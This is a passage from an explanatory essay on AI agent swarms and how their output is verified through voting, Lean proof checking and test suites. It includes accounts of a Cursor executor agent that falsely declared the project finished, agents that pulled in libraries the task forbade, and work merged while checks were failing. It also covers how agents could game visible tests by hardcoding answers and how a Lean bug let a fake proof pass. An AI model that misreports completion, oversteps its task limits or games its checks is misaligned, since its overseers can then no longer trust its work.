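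Newer results also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges gave about as much information as two independent judges would, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.44. The best judge alone did better than the panel.

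Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 in a harder one. Both counts are small but far higher than pairwise correlations would predict. The excess remained when only one model from each company was included.

### Averaging estimates

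For numerical answers, an average can be close to the truth even if every estimate is wrong, as Galton's crowd showed with the ox. If each estimate has a shared bias *b* and an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* estimates has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*n*

More estimates shrink the second term but leave the bias unchanged.

Brenne and Meske tested this by asking GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same eight questions 30 times each. They also combined ten answers from each model into a mixed group of 30. Five questions asked for rough quantities, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, and three asked for a company's future share price or number of subscribers, with the company's name removed.

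The researchers report that averaging reduced the error in nearly every case. This is to be expected, because the error of an average can never be larger than the average error of the individual estimates. The size of the reduction is more informative, and it varied widely. Gemini's estimates of how many units of blood people donate each day were off by 17% on average, but their mean was off by only 1%, because some estimates were too high and others too low. Claude's estimates of one share price were off by 22.55% on average, and so was their mean, which can happen only if all 30 estimates were too high or all 30 were too low.

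The mixed group helped most on the subway question. GPT-5 and Gemini usually guessed too high and Claude too low, so combining them reduced the error from 110% to 72%. But the average of Claude's estimates alone was off by only 41%. The mixed average beat all three single-model averages on just three of the eight questions. Mixing models offers some protection against picking the worst one, but someone who knows which model is best for a question may do better using it alone. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also finds that shared errors limit the benefit of combining small models' answers on rough estimates of this kind.

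### Agreement without evidence

Agents can also make the same mistake by copying each other. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied such copying in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, using a choice with no right answer. Each agent in a simulated group started with one of two meaningless options, picked at random. Then, one at a time, agents saw which option each of the others currently favoured and chose again. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that the prompts didn't ask agents to side with the majority, and that agents couldn't remember previous rounds.

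If *m* is the share of agents that favour option A minus the share that favour option B, the next agent chooses A with a probability of about

*P*(*m*) = ½ × [ tanh(β × *m*) + 1 ]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. Suppose 60% of the group favours A, so *m* is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses A about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3.5, it chooses A 80% of the time. Once 80% of the group favours A, that rises to 98.5%, so a small random lead soon becomes a consensus.

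β varied between models and usually fell as groups grew. Groups running on Llama 3 70B stopped reaching full agreement at around 30 agents and those on GPT-4o at around 80, while the limit for GPT-4 Turbo was about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached it with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. All these models are old by now, but the more capable ones generally held larger groups together, so newer models may well do the same.

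In this experiment, a thousand agents agreed although none had any evidence for its choice. The study doesn't show that they would abandon a correct answer they had good reasons for. Following a majority can be sensible, since by the jury theorem a majority of independent voters is usually more likely to be right than any one of them. But it is risky when an agent sees only a list of votes, because it can't tell how many of the others were copying too.

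Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and each would be right 60% of the time on its own. The first two give the same answer and the other 998 follow them. The vote is 1,000 to 0, but it contains only two independent judgements, and when two such judgements agree, they are wrong 31% of the time. A shared database can have the same effect if one agent posts a wrong figure and 50 others repeat it in their reports. An orchestrator that counts the reports will then wrongly treat the figure as confirmed by 50 agents.

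### Teams and their best member

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion lets the agent that knows most convince the others when they disagree. Teams of four agents discussed each problem for four rounds, and on standard benchmarks they fell 6% to 41% short of their best member.

These figures need careful interpretation because the "best member" is chosen separately for each question. They compare the teams with an ideal team that gives the right answer whenever at least one member knows it. The table also compares the teams with the best single model.

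| Benchmark | Majority vote | Team after discussion | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79% |

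The teams fell clearly behind the best single model only in mathematics. On the other four benchmarks they were within two percentage points of it, a difference that means little with 100 problems per benchmark. Discussion did better than a plain vote, most noticeably on the very hard questions. These results show that discussion fails to bring out much of what the members collectively know, and it costs several times as much as asking the best model alone. They don't show that discussion makes a team much worse than its best model.

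The evidence for a harmful effect is stronger in a survival exercise that psychologists use with human groups. The team has crashed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by usefulness. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it NASA's reasoning about every item. The team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's. Telling the other agents who the expert was didn't help, as the team still had 82% more error, although earlier studies found that human teams match their expert once they know who it is.

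The transcripts suggest that teams did worse than their expert because they compromised. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but suggested ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. Performance was worse in teams that compromised more and better in teams that deferred to the expert. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert.

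These agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small and old, so newer models may defer more readily. Compromise also helped when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking. The result barely got worse, because the other agents diluted its advice too.

### Different models, private answers and recorded dissent

Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In the leaderboard data from Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only two to seven percentage points more than models from different companies, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. Most of the agreement would therefore remain if a swarm drew its models from different companies. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) concludes that combining models improves accuracy only to the extent that it makes their errors less correlated. A developer should therefore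 measure which models fail on different questions rather than assume it from their names. Adding weaker models for variety can also make results worse, as in the test on Colombian law, because a plain vote counts them as much as the best model.

Giving agents different material may work as well as giving them different models. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers based on the same model identified members of the public in recordings of city council meetings, each using a different form of input. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones that neither of the others made, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. A swarm could similarly send agents to different sources or have them use different methods.

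Another remedy is to have agents answer privately before they see what others think. In the example of the thousand agents answering in turn, this would give a thousand judgements instead of two. But Pappu and colleagues collected individual opinions before each discussion, and the agents still compromised. So the private answers also need to count in the final decision, for example through a vote that the discussion can't change. Pappu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, which found that when agents debate and then vote, nearly all the gain comes from the vote.

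Agents that are kept apart can't learn from each other. Separate teams, such as the ten teams of ten in Wang and colleagues' experiments, let agents learn from their teammates while preventing any team from copying another.

The final report should also record how the agents voted. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. If the majority leads by *d* votes, it is right with probability

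1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*)

This is the formula from the million-step experiment, applied to one step. Only the lead matters, so a vote of 8 to 6 is no more convincing than a vote of 2 to 0. Meyerson and colleagues' agents kept voting until the lead was large enough. A swarm with a fixed number of votes can't do that, but it can pass close votes to a person.

Disagreement between models is also informative in practice. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a neural network to combine forecasts from several models, then looked for simple formulas that reproduced what the network had learned. The simplest useful formula measured only how much the models disagreed.

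However, the formula for the lead assumes independent votes. If 1,000 independent agents split 700 to 300, the majority would almost certainly be right. With an error correlation of 0.2, the same split is only about as convincing as a divided vote among five agents. Recording dissent also doesn't help with questions that every agent gets wrong, because a unanimous vote gives no reason to check the answer again. In the test of 15 leading models, all 15 were wrong on one question in 30 in the larger set.

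## Checking by computer proof

A proof assistant checks each step of a proof, regardless of how many agents believe the conclusion. It can therefore catch a mistake that every agent makes, which a vote among them would miss. The best-known argument for using one comes from a proof that human referees could not fully check.

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It reduced the problem to a large but finite number of cases and used computer programs to check many of them, so the referees received about 250 pages of notes and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. After four years of work, the panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*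 still published it in 2005.

Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to write out the whole proof, including the calculations, in a form that proof assistants could check. He and about 20 collaborators finished in 2014. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, describe his difficulty as general, since mathematical proofs increasingly stretch the limits of what people can understand.

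### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a statement, such as "the square of every even number is even", and a proof. In this example, if *n* is even, then *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*, so *n*² = 4*k*² = 2 × 2*k*², which is even. Lean stores this argument as a *proof term*, a complete record that works like a small program. The program takes any number *n* and a *k* showing that *n* is even, and returns 2*k*² with a calculation showing that *n*² is twice that number.

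Agents rarely write proof terms directly. They write short commands, such as one that simplifies both sides of an equation, and Lean builds the term. The parts of Lean that do this are large and may contain bugs, but any bugs there should do no harm, because a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks the finished term. It checks that each step follows from what came before and that the result matches the statement. If an agent returned *k*² instead of 2*k*² in the example, the term would need a proof that 4*k*² = 2*k*² for every *k*, which is false, so the kernel would reject the term.

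Every proof relies on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and the third allows treating equivalent objects as one. Anyone can add more, so an agent could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in a single line by declaring it an axiom.

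Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, *sorry*. Lean issues a warning when it finds one and continues checking the file. Agents can therefore divide a proof much as they did on Prove2Me, with each gap becoming a task for another agent. A reader can check whether a theorem is finished by running the command *#print axioms*, which lists every assumption the proof relies on, including any *sorry* left in a lemma it uses, even indirectly.

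The kernel receives no information about who wrote a proof. Whether the author is a famous mathematician or a careless agent, the proof passes if it has no gaps and fails if it has one. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend helped formalize the prime number theorem. Each took one goal from a "blueprint", the project's dependency graph. The organizers could accept help from strangers because Lean would reject any incorrect proof.

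For the same reason, a swarm can safely make thousands of wrong attempts for each right one. If a thousand copies of a model rely on the same false claim, Lean rejects all thousand proofs. The size of a project also matters less. In Lean, an agent can apply a lemma only if it also proves that the lemma's conditions hold, which rules out the mismatches between articles that threatened the classification of finite simple groups. The kernel checks every lemma equally strictly, even in a proof as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem.

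### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but someone first has to translate the original question into that statement, and small conventions can change its meaning. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, for example, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The equation (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n*, which most people would accept, is therefore false as a statement about all natural numbers, because for *n* = 0 the left side is 0 + 1 = 1.

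If a conjecture contains this expression, an agent may find the counterexample *n* = 0 in seconds and submit a valid disproof unrelated to the mathematician's question. The translator should have required *n* to be at least 1, or used the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1. A translation can also make a hard problem trivially true. For example, any theorem about natural numbers *n* that assumes *n* − 1 > *n* is true, whatever its conclusion, because no such number exists.

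The definitions behind a statement can be wrong as well. In *MENTA v6*, a post on the Lean community's forum, González (2025) announced that he had formalized an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis and that Lean had verified it without *sorry*. Five minutes later, another user pointed to a comment in the code that described one definition as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Lean can check theorems about a placeholder, but they aren't theorems about the zeta function.

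Swarms make translation errors more harmful because they solve the easy problems first, and these errors often make a problem easy. Suppose a site lists 1,000 open problems, and 50 of them are easy only because they were mistranslated into Lean. If agents solve 90% of those 50 but only 2% of the other 950, Lean will accept 45 proofs of mistranslated problems and 19 proofs of correctly translated ones. About 70% of the accepted proofs would not solve the original problem, even though 95% of the translations were correct and Lean checked every proof correctly.

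Left to Solve, the site where volunteers' agents work on open problems, faces this difficulty. According to Tom's Guide, it separates proofs awaiting review, results already known and solutions to misstated problems. The total of 2,616 reported by 30 November 2026 is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the number of open problems agents solved there.

The best protection is a statement that experts wrote and examined before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll, for example, added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib more than a year before anyone claimed to have proved it there (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). The program *comparator* can then confirm that a finished project proves the reference statement and not a similar one. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system that turns research papers into Lean proofs, also takes its target statements from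 a separate file. In its main test, it formalized all seven target theorems from two papers without leaving a *sorry*.

Both papers concerned problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, whose hundreds of open questions have become a popular test for AI. Most open questions lack a statement as carefully vetted as that of the Riemann hypothesis. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 formal conjectures, took 50 from a library that Google DeepMind maintains and translated the other 18 automatically.

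Researchers also have to restate some questions before Lean can check an answer. One of these problems asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark needed claims that an agent could prove or disprove, so the researchers replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

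A statement is much shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who knows Lean can check that the line states the theorem correctly. For the Riemann hypothesis, a reader also has to check the definition of the zeta function, and statements about fluids or quantum fields depend on many more definitions.

Public claims can go further than an accurate formal statement. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. Woit is a harsh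 critic of the project, and his post is not a full review. But if he is right about the description, even a correct Lean proof would leave the existence part of the problem unsolved.

### The bug of September 2026

Lean is a program and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean marking a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem as correct. In September 2026, the security company found the cause in a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition of the function correctly gives an empty text, but the faster compiled version returned the entire text.

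An agent could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it wasn't. Any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from a contradiction.

The trick needs *native_decide*, a shortcut that runs compiled code and trusts the result instead of having the kernel retrace the calculation, so the kernel was not at fault. Using *native_decide* adds an extra axiom, which *#print axioms* displayed for the fake proof. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after it.

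Trail of Bits names no published result that the bug affected. The bug can't have affected a theorem that depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, because the *native_decide* shortcut would appear as a fourth axiom. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends only on those three, and Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) reports that Lean also checked the Fermat proof against the standard axioms. Anyone who relies on a theorem that used *native_decide* in an affected version of Lean should check it again.

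Mereja also reports that in summer 2026 a bug in the kernel itself briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. One sentence from a news aggregator is weak evidence, but such a bug would be more serious because checking the list of axioms would not reveal it.

Such bugs matter more when a swarm searches for proofs. Trail of Bits found this one while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, so models can already help find them. A person writing an ordinary proof would almost never ask for a byte at an astronomically large position. Thousands of agents that earn credit for each accepted proof may try many stranger things. If one of those attempts works, Lean's record with human users can't be used to predict how many false proofs it will accept from a swarm.

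The main defence is to run a second kernel that other people wrote in another language. The two kernels are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Swarms of similar agents lack this independence. Checking a proof also takes little work compared with finding one. For the Riemann proof, the checkers nanoda and con-leche took about 28 minutes and 3 minutes respectively, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

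Separate kernels all implement the same logic, so they could still share a flaw in Lean's rules. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, address this with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory contains no contradiction. None of these programs can detect a badly translated question, because they all check the same translated statement.

### Hundreds of results at a time

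In *formal proof search*, agents write candidate proofs directly in Lean and keep the ones Lean accepts. One such search in May 2026 reportedly settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (9%).

Such percentages need careful interpretation. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses another project, in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős problems marked "open" and experts evaluated its answers in ordinary language. The figure associated with the project, 13 out of 700, isn't a success rate, because the 13 include existing solutions the system found in the literature and nobody had separately confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Lean can't help with either point, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is new.

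The largest release so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, and Hindustan Times (2026) reports that its agents solved at least 372. This seems slightly too generous, because the 372 are "families" of results, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*), and OpenAI described the contents as solutions to open problems or significant progress on them (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*).

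If each family solved one problem, the model would have solved about 9% of the problems. But OpenAI chose which results to publish and has not released data on the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem it tends to fail on.

Only 127 of the 372 results, about a third, came with a formal proof. OpenAI had supplied one for each of the ten results it published in August, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The company promised to add more to the October collection. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalization.

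People have to check the rest. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. Lean reliably catches this kind of mistake. More errors will probably come to light, because people had only had one day to read hundreds of research papers, many of them over 100 pages long.

The October release is also weak evidence about swarms. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model. If it is true, the release resembles the brain study in that many agents worked on separate problems with little need to communicate. The average result took about as much computation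 as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The start-up Axiom Math is a better example of many agents building one formal work. Its agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company imposed only a loose hierarchy on the agents and that they found tasks for themselves.

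The agents were translating known mathematics, so the main benefit is a foundation for checking new work. Its quality depends on whether its definitions match the book's. If two definitions conflict, some proof that needs both will fail, but a slightly wrong definition used throughout can go unnoticed until someone tries to prove a result that depends on the difference.

### Where the Navier–Stokes and Riemann claims stand

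As of early December 2026, the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis has much stronger independent support than the one for Navier–Stokes. Both problems are on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of Millennium Prize Problems.

| | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | OpenAI, 8 September 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, 20 November 2026 |
| Claimed result | Smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time | The zeros that matter all have real part ½ |
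| Source of the argument | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | One mathematician working with Claude, mostly in October and November |
| Formal proof | GPT-6 Astra, 17 hours | About 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files |
| Outside certification | Apparently none yet | Lean and Mathlib communities, 21 November |
| Prize | OpenAI will not claim it | Undecided |

OpenAI says a swarm of agents produced its Navier–Stokes result. The company started with about 100 agents on the related Euler equations, then put 10,000 on the main problem, where they exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The agents found the argument, and a different model then formalized it.

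The Clay Institute poses the Navier-Stokes problem in four versions, two of which amount to a disproof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have proved both. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force drives it until its speed grows without limit. The official rules allow such a force, but the result does not settle whether this can happen without one.

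OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to the paper and the Lean code, so outsiders can repeat the computer check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the result, but that its importance still depends on further scrutiny. Shortly after the announcement, International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the proof.

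A formal proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions and did not get an answer. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that data from their use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped improve its models.

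For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library instead of a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints their statement. According to the statement, experts had vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's version, and several kernels accepted it. The checkers worked on an export that contains no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere.

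Sutherland published a separate log showing that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The theorems include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but not for wider families. He also checked whether other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis could be derived from the proof, which is a good test of whether the formal statement means what it should. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that on 22 November he was still running some checks, including one of the full export with Lean's standard kernel. The checks he had finished found no errors.

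The proof is also relevant to one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, which claims that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If all the nontrivial zeros have real part ½, this claim is true even if the manuscript's argument contains a mistake.

It is unclear whether a swarm proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's note describes months of work with Claude and lists steps in October and November, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). He chose the direction, and Claude outpaced him near the end. Published accounts of the note mention no swarm, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* stresses that Alpöge describes a research collaboration, without a procedure that the public could repeat. He reached the generalized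 hypothesis on 16 November and released 17 million lines of Lean code four days later. Many agents may have worked on the code in parallel, but that is a guess based on its size.

The Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award the prize when International Business Times published *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) in December. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president said the rules predate AI.

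Acceptance may take a while because nobody fully understands the proof yet, including Alpöge, who says he has not mastered some of the mathematics in it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can now drop that assumption without understanding the proof or even reading the code. But they need to understand the proof's method before they can adapt it to other problems.

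Agents may also be able to help make computer proofs readable. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups began deriving readable accounts of the Yang–Mills proof with AI agents within hours of the code's release. Lean can't check whether such an account describes the proof correctly, so a person has to compare the two or trust the agent that wrote it.

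## Checking by running the code

Most software has no proof of correctness, so programmers rely on tests. A large program can have tens of thousands of them.

Tests suit swarms because an agent can get results in seconds or minutes without asking anyone. It changes the code, runs the tests, reads which ones failed and tries again. The failed tests also serve as a list of tasks, and each agent can take a different one. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, often gives feedback even faster by rejecting code that breaks the rules of the language.

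However, a test suite checks only the behaviour it samples. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. If a bug affects a share *q* of all inputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

A bug that affects one input in a million therefore has a 90% chance of escaping 100,000 tests.

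Even this is too optimistic when agents can see the tests. The formula assumes that the choice of tests has nothing to do with the code, but agents keep changing the code until those tests pass. In the extreme case, an agent could write a program that only looks up the expected answers in a stored list. It would pass every test and fail on almost any other input.

### A C compiler with another compiler as its reference

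*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment Carlini ran at Anthropic in February 2026. Sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler for C, the language of most of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). They had no orchestrator or internet access. Each agent chose a task, claimed it by writing a file to a shared folder, merged its work through Git and started again with a fresh context. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families.

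Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He looked for good existing test suites for compilers and wrote scripts that built open-source programs, because he found that agents solve the wrong problem unless the checker is nearly perfect. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks to keep such changes out of the shared version. To save time, an agent could run a random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had a different sample and kept it from run to run, so that it could notice when it had broken something. Sixteen agents with 10% samples would together cover about four fifths of the tests.

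While many separate tests were failing, the agents could easily divide the work. Later, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the test moved some of them back to GCC and tried again. For example, with 64 selected files, it could move 32 to GCC. If the kernel still failed, at least one of the other 32 was at fault. If it worked, the search could continue among the 32 files moved to GCC. Halving the group six times would narrow the search to one file. Since each agent could start from a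 different selection, the agents could fix different bugs at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another search.

*Differential testing* means running two programs on the same input and comparing their behaviour. GCC provided the reference behaviour for the whole kernel, so nobody had to write down what each kernel file should do.

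The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could compile and run the video game Doom. But it still depended on GCC in places. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, Linux starts booting in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for this stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. It could not build every project, and its most optimized code ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimizations off.

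Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and fixes often broke what had worked before. Carlini, who used to test companies' products for security holes, warns that when tests pass, people can easily assume the job is done.

### A browser with a looser target

In January 2026, before its work on SQLite, Cursor had a swarm build a web browser called FastRender. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. He told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that the swarm peaked at about 2,000 agents, with around 300 on each machine (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

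Cursor first gave all agents equal roles and had them claim tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

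Separate roles worked better, though Cursor needed several attempts, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In one version, a planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers and a judge decided whether to continue. Each round had to wait for its slowest worker. Cursor then had the executor do the planning too, which gave it too much to do. The executor stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished too early.

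In Cursor's final version, a planner is responsible for the whole project and can give parts of it to sub-planners, which can divide their parts again. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, without communicating with the others, and sends back a report with any concerns. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged all the workers' output because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

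Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). A programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile it and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reports that the project did not compile cleanly after any of the latest 100 changes, and that agents' work had entered the project while automatic checks were failing.

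Lin's later account helps explain this. When Cursor required every change to be correct, a single typing error could stop the swarm, and many agents would try to fix it at once. So Cursor tolerated a small, steady rate of errors. The critic's sample of 100 changes covers only six minutes of work at the peak rate of about 1,000 changes an hour, so it doesn't show that the browser never compiled. But Cursor had published no working version that outsiders could check. Lin concludes that such a system needs a separate clean version, which an agent regularly repairs before release.

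A few days later, after Cursor had added build instructions, Willison (2026) got the browser to run, as he describes in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page was readable, but its buttons looked wrong and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison took these faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

The agents' task was to build a browser from scratch, but they used some existing code. Lin told Willison that one agent had added QuickJS, an existing program for running JavaScript, although other agents were already writing one. It added QuickJS so that it could continue its own work, and planned to remove it later. Agents also copied in Taffy, a library that arranges the elements of a page. Lin blames his instructions, which didn't say what agents had to write themselves. He says that listing the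 forbidden libraries for a later run corrected the problem.

The critic then built a browser with one agent. Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for the swarm. The browser displayed Willison's blog with everything in the right place. The comparison shows that the number of lines is a poor measure of progress towards a working browser. It doesn't show that one agent can match 2,000, because the two browsers differ in scope and a person directed the single agent.

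### A port with a million checks already written

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project with a much clearer target. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers decide when to free memory. Mistakes led to crashes and to leaks, in which a program uses more and more memory. Rust frees memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after freeing it.

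The Zig version of Bun had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. In May 2026, agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated it into Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is again a developer's account of its own product.

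His main advantage was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks.

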